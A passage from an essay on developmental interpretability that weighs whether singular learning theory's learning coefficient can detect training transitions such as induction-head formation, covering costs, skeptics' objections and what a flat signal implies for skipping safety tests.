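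Storing checkpoints is cheap. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a thousand checkpoints take 14 terabytes. Measuring them may cost more. At the speed Urdshals and colleagues reached on a model of this size, a thousand LLC estimates would take almost five months on one graphics processor. A company that trains large models could easily pay for that, but outside researchers depend on the checkpoints that companies release. The method's developers acknowledged that they would have to train large models themselves or work with other labs.

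Skeptics expect the behaviours that matter most to be spread over a large share of a model's parameters. Training might produce such a behaviour without a transition, or through very many tiny transitions that average out into a smooth curve. Either way, researchers could not date its formation or trace it to a small set of heads. Skeptics also argue that a partial account is not enough for safety work, because an explanation that covers a third of an effect leaves too much room for surprise. Even the induction head does only moderately well by that standard, since Scherlis's simple rule for its attention recovered about two-thirds of its contribution.

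Some skeptics also think the stages in the two-layer model have a simpler explanation. On this account, several abilities depend on components that other parts of the model must supply first, so each ability improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the small-model results don't show that singular learning theory adds much. The explanation and the theory are compatible, since one describes why learning speeds up and the other offers a way to measure it. But if the simpler explanation is enough to predict the stages, a match between the LLC and the stages supports the usefulness of the measurement more than it supports the theory.

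The two sides also disagree about how sudden these changes are, partly because of the choice of time scale. Skeptics note that known transitions seem to take more than about 5% of training in log time. The induction stage in the two-layer model lasts for one doubling of the step count in a 50,000-step run, which is 6% of log time and 17% of the steps. Pythia 1B's first induction head crossed Xu's threshold within an interval of 488 steps out of 143,000, which is 0.3% of the steps but 6% of log time. An early transition can therefore be very short in steps, which is the scale that matters for deciding when to stop and inspect a model.

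Existing evidence does not settle whether the behaviours of most concern are diffuse. Induction heads and OLMo's attention sinks change fast, whereas function-vector heads strengthen gradually and Pythia 1B slowly learns bracket matching with a circuit of 26 components. Researchers found all of these because they were easy to describe, so the list probably leans towards simple, localised behaviours. An estimate of how often transitions occur based on this list will be too high.

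At least one skeptic is more willing to accept the narrower claim that the coefficient could show researchers where to look if a run contains a reasonable number of transitions. With the error rates in the first row of the earlier table, researchers who inspected only the 270 signalled intervals would find 90 of the 100 real changes while doing 27% of the work. If the sensitivity were only 30%, they would inspect 210 intervals and find 30 changes, compared with 21 if they chose the intervals at random. A signal that is correct one time in three is worth following up when doing so takes little work, but it doesn't justify announcing that a model has acquired a new ability.

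### What silence is worth

A developer might want to skip an expensive round of safety tests because a developmental method has detected no change since the last one. Suppose real changes occur in 10% of intervals, and the method detects 90% of them and gives false alarms in 20% of the other intervals. Skipping the tests then looks reasonable, because only 1.4% of the intervals in which the method detects nothing contain a real change. But the 90% was measured on induction heads. If the method detects only 30% of subtler changes, the 1.4% becomes 8.9%, almost the same as the 10% the developer would have assumed without running the method.

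One hypothesis would make it more informative when a method detects no change. Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* describes work on small toy networks in which researchers compared the jumps of a Bayesian learner with those of ordinary training. Training did not show all of the Bayesian jumps, but the researchers suspect that every jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart. If so, every sudden change would in principle affect the quantities that singular learning theory describes. The effect would still have to be large enough for the estimator to detect, and the hypothesis doesn't cover gradual changes.

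Treating a flat curve as evidence that no developmental change occurred also goes beyond what the estimator was designed for. Its developers say that they care less about exact values than about order, so that a model with a higher true coefficient gets a higher estimate. A flat curve is harder to interpret because it may mean that the coefficient stayed the same, that it changed by less than the noise, or that a rise in one part of the model cancelled a fall in another. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of opposition between heads in the two layers of their small model.

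A method's failure to detect a change would be more informative if researchers knew how small a change it can detect. They could measure this by weakening the induction transition. They could train a set of models on artificial text with less and less repetition, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider did, until the heads barely form, or use the Hapax rule on only some of the repeated pairs. For each model, they would record how much the induction heads lower the average loss and whether the method still detects a change. If the method stopped working once the heads lowered the loss by less than 0.01 nats, its failure to detect a change would not be evidence against the formation of an ability that lowers the loss by 0.0002 nats.

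The detection limit would hold for one kind of change, at one model size and checkpoint spacing, with one set of sampler settings. Under those conditions, a developer could say that no induction-type change above a stated size had occurred between two checkpoints. The developer would still have to directly test any behaviour that is rare in the test data, spread over many components or slow to develop.
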